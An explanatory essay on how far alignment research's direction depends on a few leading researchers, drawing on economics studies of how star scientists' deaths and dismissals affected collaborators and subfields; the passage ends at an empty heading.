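# How much the direction of alignment research depends on a few researchers

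## What it means for a field to depend on a few people

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It is one part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes testing models for dangerous abilities, securing them and making policy about them. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and whose writings drew in many of today's prominent researchers. Most academics dismissed the subject as fringe until quite recently, so for years few people outside a small circle worked on it. Many more people work on it now, and how far the field's direction still depends on a few of them is an open question. It depends on them to the extent that everyone else would work on different problems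 if those few had never taken up the subject, or gave it up tomorrow.

Alignment researchers work in companies, non-profits, universities and government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have alignment teams, and many researchers believe they can study the newest models only from inside an AI company. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research run largely on donations. Berkeley has the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016, and the United States government has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Newcomers often enter the field through training programmes like MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with mentors.

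These organisations share people and funders. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had come from OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government centre. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, supports non-profits, universities and individual researchers. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which warns that in such a small community "a select few ideas can come to dominate the field's priorities".

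### Direction, concentration and dependence

That warning is about direction, meaning which questions a field works on and with which methods. Direction can change independently of output, which is how much the field produces. An agenda is the set of questions and methods that a field or team treats as worth working on, so a field changes direction when its members move their time from one agenda to another. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) point out in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that economists have mostly studied what speeds science up or slows it down, and have left its direction to sociologists and philosophers. As a result, much of the best evidence consists of counts of papers, citations and grants, and researchers have to infer changes in direction from them.

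Concentration is the share of a field's people, papers, money or links that the largest few hold. Dependence is how much the field's direction would differ without a given person. An invented example shows why the two should not be confused.

A field's direction depends on a researcher if the field would work on different problems without them. Suppose Ana and Ben work in separate fields of forty researchers each. Ana writes half of all the papers in her field. She is fast and well funded, but her questions are the obvious next ones and several colleagues have the same training. If she retired, they would take over her grants and write much the same papers a year later. Ben publishes something short every other year, usually a list of open problems. Students choose their thesis topics from it, and the main funder calls Ben before deciding on a grant. His field would work on different problems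 without him, but someone counting papers would see nothing unusual there and would worry about Ana's field instead.

For questions about a field's direction, a leading researcher is someone whose choice of problems many others follow. Ben fits this definition, but Ana may not. Economists who study the loss of eminent scientists identify "stars" or "superstars" by funding, citations, patents, prizes and membership of national academies. Ana would easily meet these criteria, but Ben might not. Many real stars are presumably a bit of both, but because the definitions differ, results about stars may not apply to intellectual leaders.

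A field depends on a few people if it would have developed differently without them. This is harder to establish than concentration, which can be measured from publication records, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed otherwise. For example, many alignment researchers took up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations go on inside a neural network, in quick succession. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge "misguided" and, according to Transformer, attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. If Hendrycks is right, far fewer researchers would be doing this work with different people in those posts. But perhaps the idea was attractive enough that they would have taken it up anyway, and the publication record would look the same in either case.

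### Why economists study deaths and dismissals

Comparing the field before and after a leading researcher leaves is a misleading way to measure its dependence on that person, because whatever prompted the departure may also have changed the field. Suppose an agenda has stopped producing results. Its leader sees this early and resigns, and two years later the team has dropped the agenda. In a before-and-after comparison, the resignation would look like the cause of the collapse, when the failing agenda caused both. Olken's lecture slides, *Leaders and Democratic Institutions*, describe the same problem in politics. Presidents are more likely to lose elections when the economy is doing badly, so a comparison of growth before and after changes of president will include a disproportionate number of recessions.

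Fields also grow and decline on their own. Azoulay and colleagues tracked the number of papers in narrow biomedical subfields before and after the death of a star scientist. The number peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but it followed the same pattern in similar subfields whose star was still alive.

Testing whether a field depends on someone requires a departure whose timing had nothing to do with how the work was going. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) uses such departures among heads of government to test whether national leaders affect economic growth. Of the 105 leaders in the data who died in office after the Second World War, 28 were assassinated, and the paper excludes them because a killing may itself follow from trouble in the country. That left deaths from illness or accident, 57 of them with usable growth figures. Growth changed after the deaths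 of autocrats, most clearly where no party or legislature had constrained them, and did not change after the deaths of democratic leaders. Dependence on a leader therefore varied with how much the surrounding institutions let one person decide, and research fields may well vary in the same way.

Jones and Olken also note a limit of every study of this kind. If each leader closely resembles the one before, growth will not change when a leader dies, however powerful leaders are. The method measures the difference between a leader and their successor. That is the right quantity for studying dependence, since a field does not depend much on a leader if someone very similar is ready to take over. But a finding of "no effect" is a poor guide to how much influence the leader had while alive.

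*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) uses the sudden deaths of elite American life scientists as natural experiments. It identifies 248 scientists, out of 10,349, who died at 67 or younger while still active in research. It then excludes 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death, because they may have rearranged their work beforehand and so distorted the baseline for a before-and-after comparison. The remaining 112 died suddenly.

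Forced dismissals can serve the same purpose. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that it used to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, finds that by the end of 1934 German universities had lost 13.6 percent of their physicists, 13.1 percent of their chemists and 18.3 percent of their mathematicians. The grounds for dismissal were unrelated to how productive the remaining colleagues were, and departments that lost nobody provide a comparison. The dictatorship also changed universities in other ways, so Waldinger checked whether shifts in funding, or the number of ardent Nazi supporters in a department, could explain the results, and concluded that they probably could not.

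### Difference-in-differences

Even when the timing of a death suits the study, fields also grow and shrink for other reasons. Economists account for this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that suffered a loss with the change in a similar group that did not. The simplest version needs four numbers, which are invented here.

| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
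|---|---|---|---|
| Subfields that lost a leading researcher | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Similar subfields that lost nobody | 50 | 42 | −8 |

The top row shows a fall of ten papers a year after the loss. The subfields that lost nobody fell by eight over the same period, so eight is the best guess at how much the top row would have fallen without the loss. The estimated effect of the loss is (30 − 40) − (42 − 50) = −2 papers a year.

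The comparison assumes that, without the loss, the affected subfields would have changed by as much as the others did, even if the two groups started at different levels. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) gives this as the method's main assumption, called parallel trends. Nobody can verify it, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had lived. The usual check is whether the two groups were moving together in the years before the loss. They were in the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied.

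Both Azoulay studies use a model in which effects multiply instead of adding, so their results are percentages. With the numbers above, the number of papers fell to 75 percent of its earlier level in the affected subfields and to 84 percent in the others. Dividing 0.75 by 0.84 gives about 0.89, so the loss reduced output by roughly 11 percent.

Much depends on how one chooses the "similar" group. The 2019 study started by matching individual papers. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist, published an article on yeast in *Science* in 1998 and died in 2003. Azoulay and colleagues matched it with articles from the same journal and year that had about as many authors and a similar citation ranking, and whose senior author was a living star within five years of Herskowitz's age. One match was an article on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The papers most closely related to the yeast article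 made up one affected subfield, and those most closely related to the hepatitis C article made up one of its comparison subfields.

This works because biomedicine is large. American medical schools and academic medical centres employ more than 200,000 faculty, mostly in small subfields that have little to do with one another, so the death of a yeast geneticist doesn't affect hepatitis research. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. Alignment research is small and its members know each other, so it may have no subfield that a leading researcher's exit wouldn't affect. Its leading researchers have also mostly left posts by resigning, often over the state of the work. Evidence about them therefore has to rely on testimony and the sequence of events, which is weaker.

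### Losing a guide, or being free of one

The death of a leading scientist could weaken a field or open it to new people. Much of what such a scientist knows is never published, and colleagues learn it by working alongside them. When the scientist dies, those who relied on their ideas may do less work, or worse work. But the field may also have followed that scientist for too long, and people with different ideas who had stayed away may now come in. Both can happen at once, to different people. Azoulay and coauthors on the earlier study suggest in an MIT news item, *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), that "for every invisible college that contracts following superstar extinction, another might expand". An invisible college is a set of researchers connected by interest in the same narrow area. The later studies found some of both effects.

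Someone else may simply take over. Graff Zivin and Azoulay initially expected roughly this, according to Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* They thought that after a star scientist died, collaborators might compete for the vacant position or settle on a successor. Ana's field would fit this pattern, since it would be concentrated but quite safe.

The hope that deaths will set a field free goes back to the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die" and a generation grows up that is used to it. People usually shorten this to the saying that science advances one funeral at a time. Azoulay and colleagues report that tests have found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. In 1978, Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested it on British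 scientists after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. The few who still rejected evolution after 1869 were older, by almost ten years on average. Among the great majority who had accepted it by then, age was unrelated to how soon they did so.

In a 1988 study of plate tectonics, Peter Messeri found nearly the opposite of what Planck had claimed. He followed 96 North American earth scientists through the 1960s. Those who had accepted moving continents by 1963, when most of the profession thought the idea absurd, were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. The gap closed and then reversed only after 1966, as opinion shifted towards the theory. Supporting a theory that most colleagues reject is risky, and senior scientists are in a better position to take that risk.

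More recent work gives Planck's view more support, though it examines whether scientists try new ideas in their own papers, which is a different question. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen tracked when new terms first appeared in biomedical articles and found that early-career scientists were more likely to use them, as Diverse: Issues in Higher Education reported. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years. The chance of writing a highly "disruptive" paper, one that later authors cite without citing the work it built on, fell with career age. Scientists who kept moving into new fields had a higher chance throughout their careers and were less attached to the literature they had met early on. The strength of the second study's evidence depends on the disruption score, which *The disruption index does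 not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects as a measure of innovation.

None of these tests measures how a senior scientist's presence affects other people's choices, which is what matters for dependence. Scientific revolutions are rare and hard to resist once the evidence is in. Azoulay and colleagues expect personal influence to matter more in ordinary research within a settled framework, where no result is decisive and many ideas compete for attention. The influence doesn't have to be deliberate. "A superstar scientist doesn't have to exert power themselves in order to be powerful," the complexity scientist Aaron Clauset told Undark. Someone who welcomes every new theory can still keep a field busy with their own questions for as long as they remain in it.

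## What happens to collaborators when a leading researcher is lost

When a leading researcher dies, collaborators will probably suffer first, because they had the most direct access to what the researcher supplied. What they lose also shows how replaceable the researcher was. A team can hire someone with the same laboratory skills, and another senior scientist can recommend its work to funders. If the collaborators relied on the researcher for ideas, a replacement is much harder to find.

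In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 life scientists who died suddenly and traced 5,267 of their co-authors. All the co-authors were faculty at American medical schools, so the results cover established colleagues but not students. The researchers counted each co-author's papers per year, giving more weight to papers in more frequently cited journals. They matched nearly all the co-authors with similar researchers whose own star collaborators were still alive, and compared the two groups.

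After the death, the co-authors' weighted output fell by 8.2 percent relative to the comparison group. Some of this decline was inevitable because they could no longer write new papers with the star. But their output of papers written without the star also fell, by about 5 percent. Azoulay and colleagues therefore report a lasting decline of 5 to 8 percent in their published abstract.

The decline grew year by year and became statistically significant only three to four years after the death. It showed no sign of reversing, which is hard to explain by grief. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the decline was slow because co-authors could keep using the star's last ideas for a while. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, also run for three to five years, so many co-authors may have felt the effect of the loss only when they next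 applied.

Most of these people were not working on a project with the star when the star died. The typical co-author had written one paper with the star, and the last joint paper was on average nine years old. It is surprising that losing such a weak connection would do permanent damage. To test whether the method produces declines by itself, Azoulay's team repeated the analysis with random, invented dates of death for the comparison group, and the estimated effect was zero.

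### Ideas, skills or access

Nobody can directly observe what two scientists exchanged over the years, so Azoulay and colleagues inferred it from which co-authors had the largest declines. Each explanation predicts the largest decline in a different group of co-authors.

| What the star may have supplied | Co-authors who should lose most | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Skills the team needed | Frequent or recent co-authors | Slightly larger losses, not statistically significant |
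| Access to grants | Those whose star had ties to NIH review panels | No larger losses |
| Introductions to other scientists | Those whose star linked many separate researchers | Slightly larger losses, not statistically significant |
| Patronage | The star's former trainees | No larger losses |
| Everyday contact | Those at the same institution | No larger losses |
| Ideas | Those working on the most similar topics | Markedly larger losses |

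To measure how similar their topics were, the researchers counted how many of the subject keywords on a co-author's papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, also appeared on the star's, leaving out joint papers. The estimates imply that output fell by about 17 percent among the quarter of co-authors with the greatest overlap, and by 6.5 percent among the rest. Output also fell more when the star's work was heavily cited, but not significantly more when the star was heavily funded, which doesn't fit well with the view that the star mattered mainly as a source of money.

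Co-authors lost nothing on average if their names and the star's always appeared in the middle of the author list on their joint papers. In the life sciences, this usually means that the two had little to do with each other. So a co-author may need to have actually worked with the star to benefit from their ideas, and an interest in the same questions may not be enough.

Azoulay and colleagues call their case for shared ideas "circumstantial", and it is weaker than the table suggests. Differences that are not statistically significant may still be large. For people who had written ten or more papers with the star, the estimates are compatible with anything from an extra loss of about 15 percent to a loss about 11 percent smaller than that of casual co-authors. The result for similar topics only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also could not test whether stars had helped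 their co-authors through friendly journal editors. Shared ideas remain the best-supported explanation, but the loss of the star's skills and access may account for some of the decline.

### Fewer papers or worse papers

Weighting papers by journal combines how much someone publishes with how good it is. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, measured the two separately. They identified 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008 and followed 9,263 pairs, each made up of one of these scientists and a surviving co-author. For every pair, they calculated a "cognitive distance" between 0 and 1 from the journals in which the two had published separately. The distance is small if those journals cite much the same literature.

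They then divided the co-authors into the closest 40 percent, a middle group and the most distant 15 percent. The middle group was barely affected, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 2 percent in the number of papers it published. The changes below are relative to that group.

| Change after the death | Close co-authors | Distant co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | −11.1% | −13.5% |
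| Papers weighted by journal | −18.3% | No significant difference |
| Papers among the most cited 15% | −10.6% | No significant difference |

Close and distant co-authors both published less, but only the close ones produced less high-quality work. Si and Wang explain this with a model in which a co-author loses two things when the star dies. One is shared, often unwritten knowledge, which matters most between people in the same area. The other is expertise that the co-author lacks, which matters most between people in different areas. With *d* for cognitive distance, the total loss is

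L(d) = w₁(1 − d)^α + w₂d^β

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much each kind of knowledge contributes to the output in question. The exponents α and β are both greater than 1, so each loss is concentrated at its own end of the scale. If both exponents are 2 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.6 for a co-author at distance 0 and 0.4 for one at distance 1, but only 0.24 at distance 0.6, where the curve is lowest. This produces the U-shape in the number of papers. For high-quality work, Si and Wang assume that w₂ is close to zero, so the loss shrinks with distance.

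This fits the idea that a biologist may need a statistician to finish papers but needs another biologist to come up with good ideas for them. However, a formal test of the U-shape was inconclusive (p = 0.16). When Si and Wang tried three other measures of distance, distant co-authors still published fewer papers, but close co-authors' losses mostly disappeared. They argue that those measures put many pairs in the wrong group, which would shrink the difference by about as much as they observed. That is plausible, and *Superstar Extinction* found larger losses among close co-authors using another measure, but the result for close co-authors is less secure than the main estimates suggest.

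### Researchers who help others

If ideas are what collaborators lose, a scientist's paper count may be a poor guide to the size of the loss. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, tested this on 149 immunologists who had died. He counted a scientist as prolific if they had ever been in the top 5 percent for both citations and journal-weighted papers. To measure helpfulness, he used the acknowledgements in *The Journal of Immunology*, where authors thank people who helped with a paper but are not co-authors. Scientists counted as helpful if they had ever been in the top 20 percent for acknowledgements in a given year.

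Oettl calls 28 of the 149 "mavens", who were helpful but not especially prolific, and 17 "lone wolves", who were prolific but seldom thanked. Another 35 were both prolific and helpful, and the remaining 69 were neither.

After a maven died, the quality-weighted output that co-authors produced without the maven fell by 14 percent relative to that of co-authors of the 69 ordinary scientists. The fall was 16 percent when the scientist who died had been both prolific and helpful. The deaths of lone wolves made no detectable difference on the same comparison, and when Oettl analysed their co-authors separately, output rose. The number of papers fell by similar amounts whichever kind of scientist had died, so the deaths of helpful scientists differed in their effect on quality.

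The effect also depended on what kind of help the researcher had given. Losing someone whom authors had thanked for criticism and advice did the most damage. Losing someone who had supplied cells or antibodies did less, presumably because a co-author can find another supplier. Losing someone who had given routine technical help had no significant effect.

These groups are small, and 17 lone wolves are too few to support a firm conclusion. Oettl also concedes that authors may thank people because of their status, and that colleagues may have expected some of the deaths. Still, his results suggest that a ranking by publications would miss some of the people others most depend on, such as mavens, who are rather like Ben in the invented example.

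### Ordinary teams

In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors of any standing, not only stars, who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They compared the 14,150 surviving co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of their matches.

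Eight years after the death, the survivors were earning about $7,000 a year (4 percent) less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15 percent. As with the life scientists, the losses grew gradually. They grew faster in technologies where inventions take less time, which suggests that some of the delay is the time a project would have taken to produce a patent.

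However, the cause seems to differ from the one in *Superstar Extinction*, which found that how much two people had worked together made little difference. Jaravel and colleagues found that it was among the best predictors of the loss. Survivors lost more if a larger share of their patents had been joint, if the partnership had been long, and if it had been recent. Most of the loss was in joint work, since the number of patents fell by about 9 percent overall but by only about 3 percent excluding those the two had invented together.

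"Team-Specific Capital and Innovation" concludes that inventors build up skills and habits that are useful only with a particular partner. This "team-specific capital" grows with each joint project, so a survivor who finds an equally talented new partner still has to start again. It takes years of working together to build, whereas a star's ideas may reach someone who has written only one paper with them. A researcher who leads a close team could be supplying both ideas and team-specific capital.

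### Why losing a department colleague is different

Leading researchers can be lost through dismissal as well as death. Most of the scientists dismissed under the Nazis in Waldinger's study were still alive but could no longer work where they had been. According to Jaravel and colleagues, he estimated that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry.

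Oettl reports that Waldinger found no evidence of such an effect from losing a colleague in the same department, either across all members of the department or among those with the same specialism. This is surprising, given how many scientists the universities had lost.

The inventors show the same pattern. In firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, Jaravel and colleagues found no harm to a dead inventor's co-workers who had never shared a patent with them. If anything, these co-workers were slightly more likely to be employed afterwards and produced slightly more patents. Co-inventors of the dead inventor's co-inventors were also unaffected. Jaravel's team cite Borjas and Doran's *Which Peers Matter?* (2015) as further evidence that the peers who matter are direct collaborators.

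Part of the explanation is that a department may contain too few of the lost researcher's co-authors to change its average much. In a department of twenty that loses one physicist, two of the remaining nineteen might have written papers with them. If those two each publish 13 percent less and nobody else changes, average output among the nineteen falls by only about 1.4 percent, which most studies would miss. But this can't fully explain the result, because people in the same specialism should include many of the co-authors, and Waldinger found no effect among them either.

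The other part is competition, because colleagues at one institution share laboratory space, internal grants and chances of promotion, and a death frees some of these for those who remain. The employer can also hire a successor, which helps the department more than it helps the star's long-standing partners. Si and Wang have some evidence that freed resources can offset a loss of ideas. Cognitively close co-authors at the star's own institution showed no significant decline relative to the middle group, while those elsewhere did. Cognitively distant co-authors at the star's institution declined most, by roughly 28 to 37 percent depending on the measure, perhaps because nobody else there had the star's expertise. Si and Wang compared co-authors in many ways, but only sharing an institution with the star made a statistically significant difference at the usual level.

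### What a team should expect

A team that loses its leading researcher probably resembles the inventors more than the scattered medical professors, because its members work together every week. Most people in the wider organisation will probably carry on much as before, while a few close collaborators lose a good deal.

Those few are likely to be early in their careers. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay and colleagues found that the effect shrank steadily with the co-author's age and was undetectable in people more than 25 years past their final degree. Among the inventors, Jaravel and colleagues found the largest losses when the person who died had earned at least as much as the survivor, and no significant loss when that person had earned less. A junior colleague who relied on the leader to criticise every draft could struggle, while a senior member with their own research agenda may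 hardly be affected.

A reasonable guess is that a collaborator in that position will produce 10 to 20 percent less good work and may not recover within a decade. The decline is easy to miss because it is delayed. A manager who reviews the team a year after the loss will probably find that output has held up, because people are still finishing projects the leader helped start.

Keeping the remaining members together should help. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers had gone bankrupt, which breaks up teams without anyone dying. Inventors who had depended on their teams went on to produce fewer and less influential patents, but those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. A leader who leaves for another employer can still read drafts and answer questions, so the loss should be milder than after a death, unless the leader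 also breaks up the team by taking much of it along.

Collaborators may also change what they work on. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* reports that their papers in the star's subfield fell by 20.7 percent after the star's death, while the earlier study found that collaborators' overall output fell by 5 to 8 percent. The two studies use different samples and measures, but the gap suggests that some collaborators moved to other questions.

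## What happens to a field's agenda when a leading researcher is lost

After a leading researcher dies, collaborators write less about the questions they shared with that person. Other people may take up those questions and approach them differently. This matters more for the field's direction than the drop in collaborators' output, because collaborators are usually a small minority of the people working on a subject. In biomedicine, they write roughly one in nine of the papers in a leading researcher's subfields.

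The main evidence comes from a 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues, who tracked whole subfields after the death of a star scientist. The earlier "Superstar Extinction" tracked only the star's co-authors, so it could not show what other researchers in the subfield did.

### Drawing the borders of a subfield

The researchers started with 12,935 elite life scientists, roughly 5 percent of the profession, and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61. Of these scientists, 229 died after a long illness, 185 died suddenly, and the circumstances of the other 38 deaths remained unclear.

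The researchers then had to decide which papers belonged to a star's subfields. They used PubMed's "related articles" function, which scores how similar two articles are based on the words in their titles and abstracts and the subject keywords that professional indexers give them. Defining subfields by citations or co-authorships would have left out some of the people the researchers were looking for, who had never worked with the star and might not cite the star either.

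For each star, Azoulay's team took the papers from the last five years of the star's life that listed the star as last author, the position that marks the head of the laboratory. They treated the articles related to each paper as one subfield. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz had 12 such papers. One had 72 related articles, eight of which had a past or present collaborator of his among the authors.

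The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields between them. Each subfield averaged fewer than four papers a year, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no articles. A "field" in this study is therefore much narrower than a discipline such as immunology or genetics.

For comparison, the researchers used 31,142 subfields of 5,809 stars who were still alive, about ten for each subfield that had lost its star. They assigned each comparison subfield the year in which the matched subfield's star died, so that it also had a period before and after.

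The study left out the star's own papers, since the count would otherwise fall just because the star had stopped publishing. It put each remaining paper in the collaborators' group if any identified author had written with the star before the death, and in the other group if none had. The staff records covered only American medical schools and people with NIH grants, so some collaborators in companies or abroad will have been put in the wrong group. This probably makes the increase among other researchers look slightly smaller than it was.

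### The estimate

The study's equation predicts the number of papers, *y*, in subfield *i* in year *t*:

E[y_it | X_it] = exp[β₀ + β₁After_it + β₂(After_it × Treat_i) + f(Age_it) + δ_t + γ_i]

"After" is 1 in the years following the death, or following the assigned year in a comparison subfield, and 0 before. "Treat" is 1 for subfields that lost their star and 0 for the rest. f(Age) accounts for the usual rise and decline of a subfield as it ages. The δ terms account for differences between calendar years, since the number of journals keeps growing. The γ terms account for each subfield's permanent features, such as how common a disease is. β₁ captures any change around the death or assigned year that both groups share, so β₂ is the effect of the death.

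Because all the terms are inside an exponential, a subfield that lost its star should have exp(β₂) times as many papers as it would otherwise have had. The ranges below follow from the reported standard errors.

| Papers by | β₂ | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The star's collaborators | −0.232 | −20.7% | −29% to −11% |
| Everyone else | 0.082 | +8.6% | +3% to +15% |
| Both together | 0.051 | +5.2% | −1% to +11% |

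Suppose a group of subfields would have produced 100 papers a year, 11 by collaborators and 89 by others. After the deaths, collaborators write about 8.7 papers and others about 96.7, for a total of about 105. About 27 average subfields together produce 100 papers a year, so a single subfield gains about one paper every five years.

The changes built up gradually and showed no sign of fading within the period studied. They are average differences in level over all the years after the death, although Undark described them as annual rates of growth and decline. Grants followed the same pattern, with the number of NIH awards supporting collaborators' papers falling by about 23 percent and the number supporting other researchers' papers rising by about 12 percent.

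The evidence that subfields grow after their star dies is weak. The 5.2 percent increase in total papers is not statistically significant at the usual level, and it excludes the star's own papers. On average, the star had been an author of about 15 percent of a subfield's papers, so the total would probably have fallen if those were counted. The study does show that a larger share of the work came from people who had never written with the star.

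### How secure the increase is

Sudden deaths provide the best test, since nobody can prepare for them. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by only 2.6 percent after sudden deaths, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and by 13.7 percent after deaths that people could anticipate. Azoulay and colleagues write that their core results hold for both kinds of death. This is true of highly cited papers, which increased by similar amounts in the two groups, but not of the total number of papers, because the number of little-cited papers seems to have fallen after sudden deaths.

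The size of the effect also depends on how one defines a subfield and how many comparison subfields one uses. With a looser definition, the increase was 12.7 percent. When the researchers merged all of a star's subfields into one, it was 28 percent. With only one comparison subfield for each affected one, it was 5 percent and not statistically significant. All these estimates are positive, but 8.6 percent is best read as one value from a wide range.

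The researchers also considered reverse causation, since stress from rivals already moving into a star's subject might have contributed to a fatal heart attack. When they excluded the stars who had died of heart attacks, the estimate rose slightly. Activity by outsiders also had not been rising in the years before the deaths.

### Who came in

A star's most obvious replacements are rivals, who already know the subject and compete for the same grants and journals. To see whether rivals accounted for the increase, the researchers calculated what fraction of each author's earlier papers were in the star's subfields.

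Papers in the star's subfields by established scientists who had never published there rose by about 12 percent. The rise was 10 percent among those who had done up to about 6 percent of their work there, and there was no increase among scientists with a larger share. For those with over a third of their papers in these subfields, the estimate was a fall of 7 percent, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The increase therefore came mostly from established researchers who were new to the subject.

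The entrants were not a new generation either. Only about 1 percent of the papers in these subfields were by scientists publishing for the first time, too few to tell whether their number changed. In a 2015 draft of the study, Azoulay and colleagues described the entrants as "not necessarily younger on average", though less likely to belong to the scientific elite when the star died.

### What they wrote

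The field's questions and methods seem to have changed by different amounts. The outsiders mostly worked on the subfield's central questions. The number of papers closely resembling the star's own rose by 9.5 percent, while the estimate for more distant papers was 2.8 percent and not statistically significant.

However, they drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by 13.7 percent, while the number that cited some did not increase. Papers with mostly recent references became more common, as did papers with recently coined combinations of keywords. There was no clear change in the number of papers with older references or older combinations.

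Outsiders also relied proportionally less on the star. The number of their papers that did not cite the star rose by 16.4 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for papers that did.

The method would have missed a more drastic change of direction, because it counts a paper as part of the subfield only if its text resembles one of the star's papers. If a scientist read the star's work, decided the whole question was a dead end and started on another, the resulting papers would probably fall outside the subfield. The finding that outsiders kept to mainstream questions is therefore partly a result of how the researchers defined a subfield.

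The new work was well cited. The researchers ranked every paper by citations against all biomedical papers from the same year and measured the change separately at each citation level.

| Citations, relative to papers of the same year | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −2.8%, not significant |
| Second quarter | +0.8%, not significant |
| Third quarter | +3.1%, not significant |
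| Top 25% to top 5% | +13.3% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26.1% |
| Top 1% | +37.7% |

This is the most convincing result in the study, because the effect grows steadily with citations and is about as large after sudden deaths as after expected ones. But before the deaths, only about two in every hundred papers by these authors were in the top 1 percent, so a 38 percent increase means less than one extra paper per hundred. Citations also show that other scientists found the work useful or interesting, which doesn't necessarily mean it was right.

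There is little sign that the outsiders overturned anything. The disruption index, a disputed measure, scores a paper by whether later authors stop citing the work it built on. The increase was concentrated in the middle of the index's range, and neither the most nor the least disruptive papers became more common. Azoulay told Undark that "It's still recognizably the same subfield", but with different ideas.

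### What might have kept them out

If outsiders enter a field after a star dies, something may have been keeping them away before. Few stars were in a position to do this by rejecting challengers' papers or grant applications. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars who died sat on the NIH panels that assess grant applications, and another three edited journals. Leaving those six out hardly changed the results.

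Azoulay and colleagues suggest instead that outsiders stay away by choice, because challenging a famous scientist looks like a poor use of their time. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman made a similar point to Undark. Scientists usually have more ideas than they can pursue, he said, and may wonder whether getting a controversial one accepted would take too much energy. A scientist who thinks this way will work on something else, even though nobody has rejected the idea.

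If a star's eminence deters people from entering a subfield, more should enter after a more eminent star dies. The researchers split the subfields in half by each of four measures of eminence and estimated the increase in each half.

| Measure of the star's eminence | Less eminent half | More eminent half |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | +6.1%, not significant | +12.3% |
| Citations | +3.7%, not significant | +13.3% |
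| NIH funding | +1.4%, not significant | +17.6% |
| Share of the subfield's papers | +6.5% | +13.1% |

The pattern is consistent but less persuasive than it looks, because a significant effect in one half and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that the two halves differ. Judging by the standard errors, chance could explain the gap on every measure except funding. In their 2015 draft, which used the same 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues found no evidence that the increase depended on the star's citations or publications. In the published study, the increase was about 3 percent and not statistically significant among members of the national academies and investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the most distinguished group in the sample. That estimate is imprecise, but if fame alone kept people out, one would expect the largest effect in this group.

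A subfield may also be hard to enter because its members largely agree, because they all know each other, or because the star's former collaborators control funding and journals. The researchers tested these possibilities in the subfields of the more highly cited half of the stars. To measure social closeness, they calculated how often two scientists who had each written with the same third person had also written with each other. They had no lists of editorial boards, so they counted the editorials that collaborators had written, reasoning that people who write many editorials are usually editors.

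| Possible barrier | Increase where the barrier is low | Increase where the barrier is high |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the subfield closely resemble one another | +22.4% | +6.9%, not significant |
| Papers cite others in the subfield more than usual | +17.5% | +10.1% |
| Members often write with each other's co-authors | +13.8% | +6.6%, not significant |
| Collaborators have editorial influence | +15.8% | +9.0%, not significant |
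| Collaborators sit on NIH panels | +14.3% | −7.5%, not significant |
| Collaborators hold much of the subfield's NIH funding | +19.0% | +8.8%, not significant |

All six rows show a difference in the same direction. But Azoulay and colleagues report that the differences between tight and loose subfields are not statistically significant, and they call the results on collaborators' control consistent, "if not always statistically significant". The six measures also describe the same subfields, so they don't confirm the pattern independently. Among the less cited stars, the pattern disappears, and on two measures it reverses, with more outsiders entering the subfields whose papers cited one another more than usual and those whose star had collaborators on NIH panels.

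These comparisons are also only correlations. A subfield whose members hold most of the funding will differ from others in many ways, and the timing of a death does not remove those differences.

If the finding about collaborators is right, a star's death is not enough to open a subfield, because former collaborators who still assess grants and edit journals can keep the old agenda going for years. There is strong evidence that the stars did not personally block people, and it is plausible that their presence discouraged people. The evidence about what else keeps a subfield closed is weaker still.

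### Planck's saying

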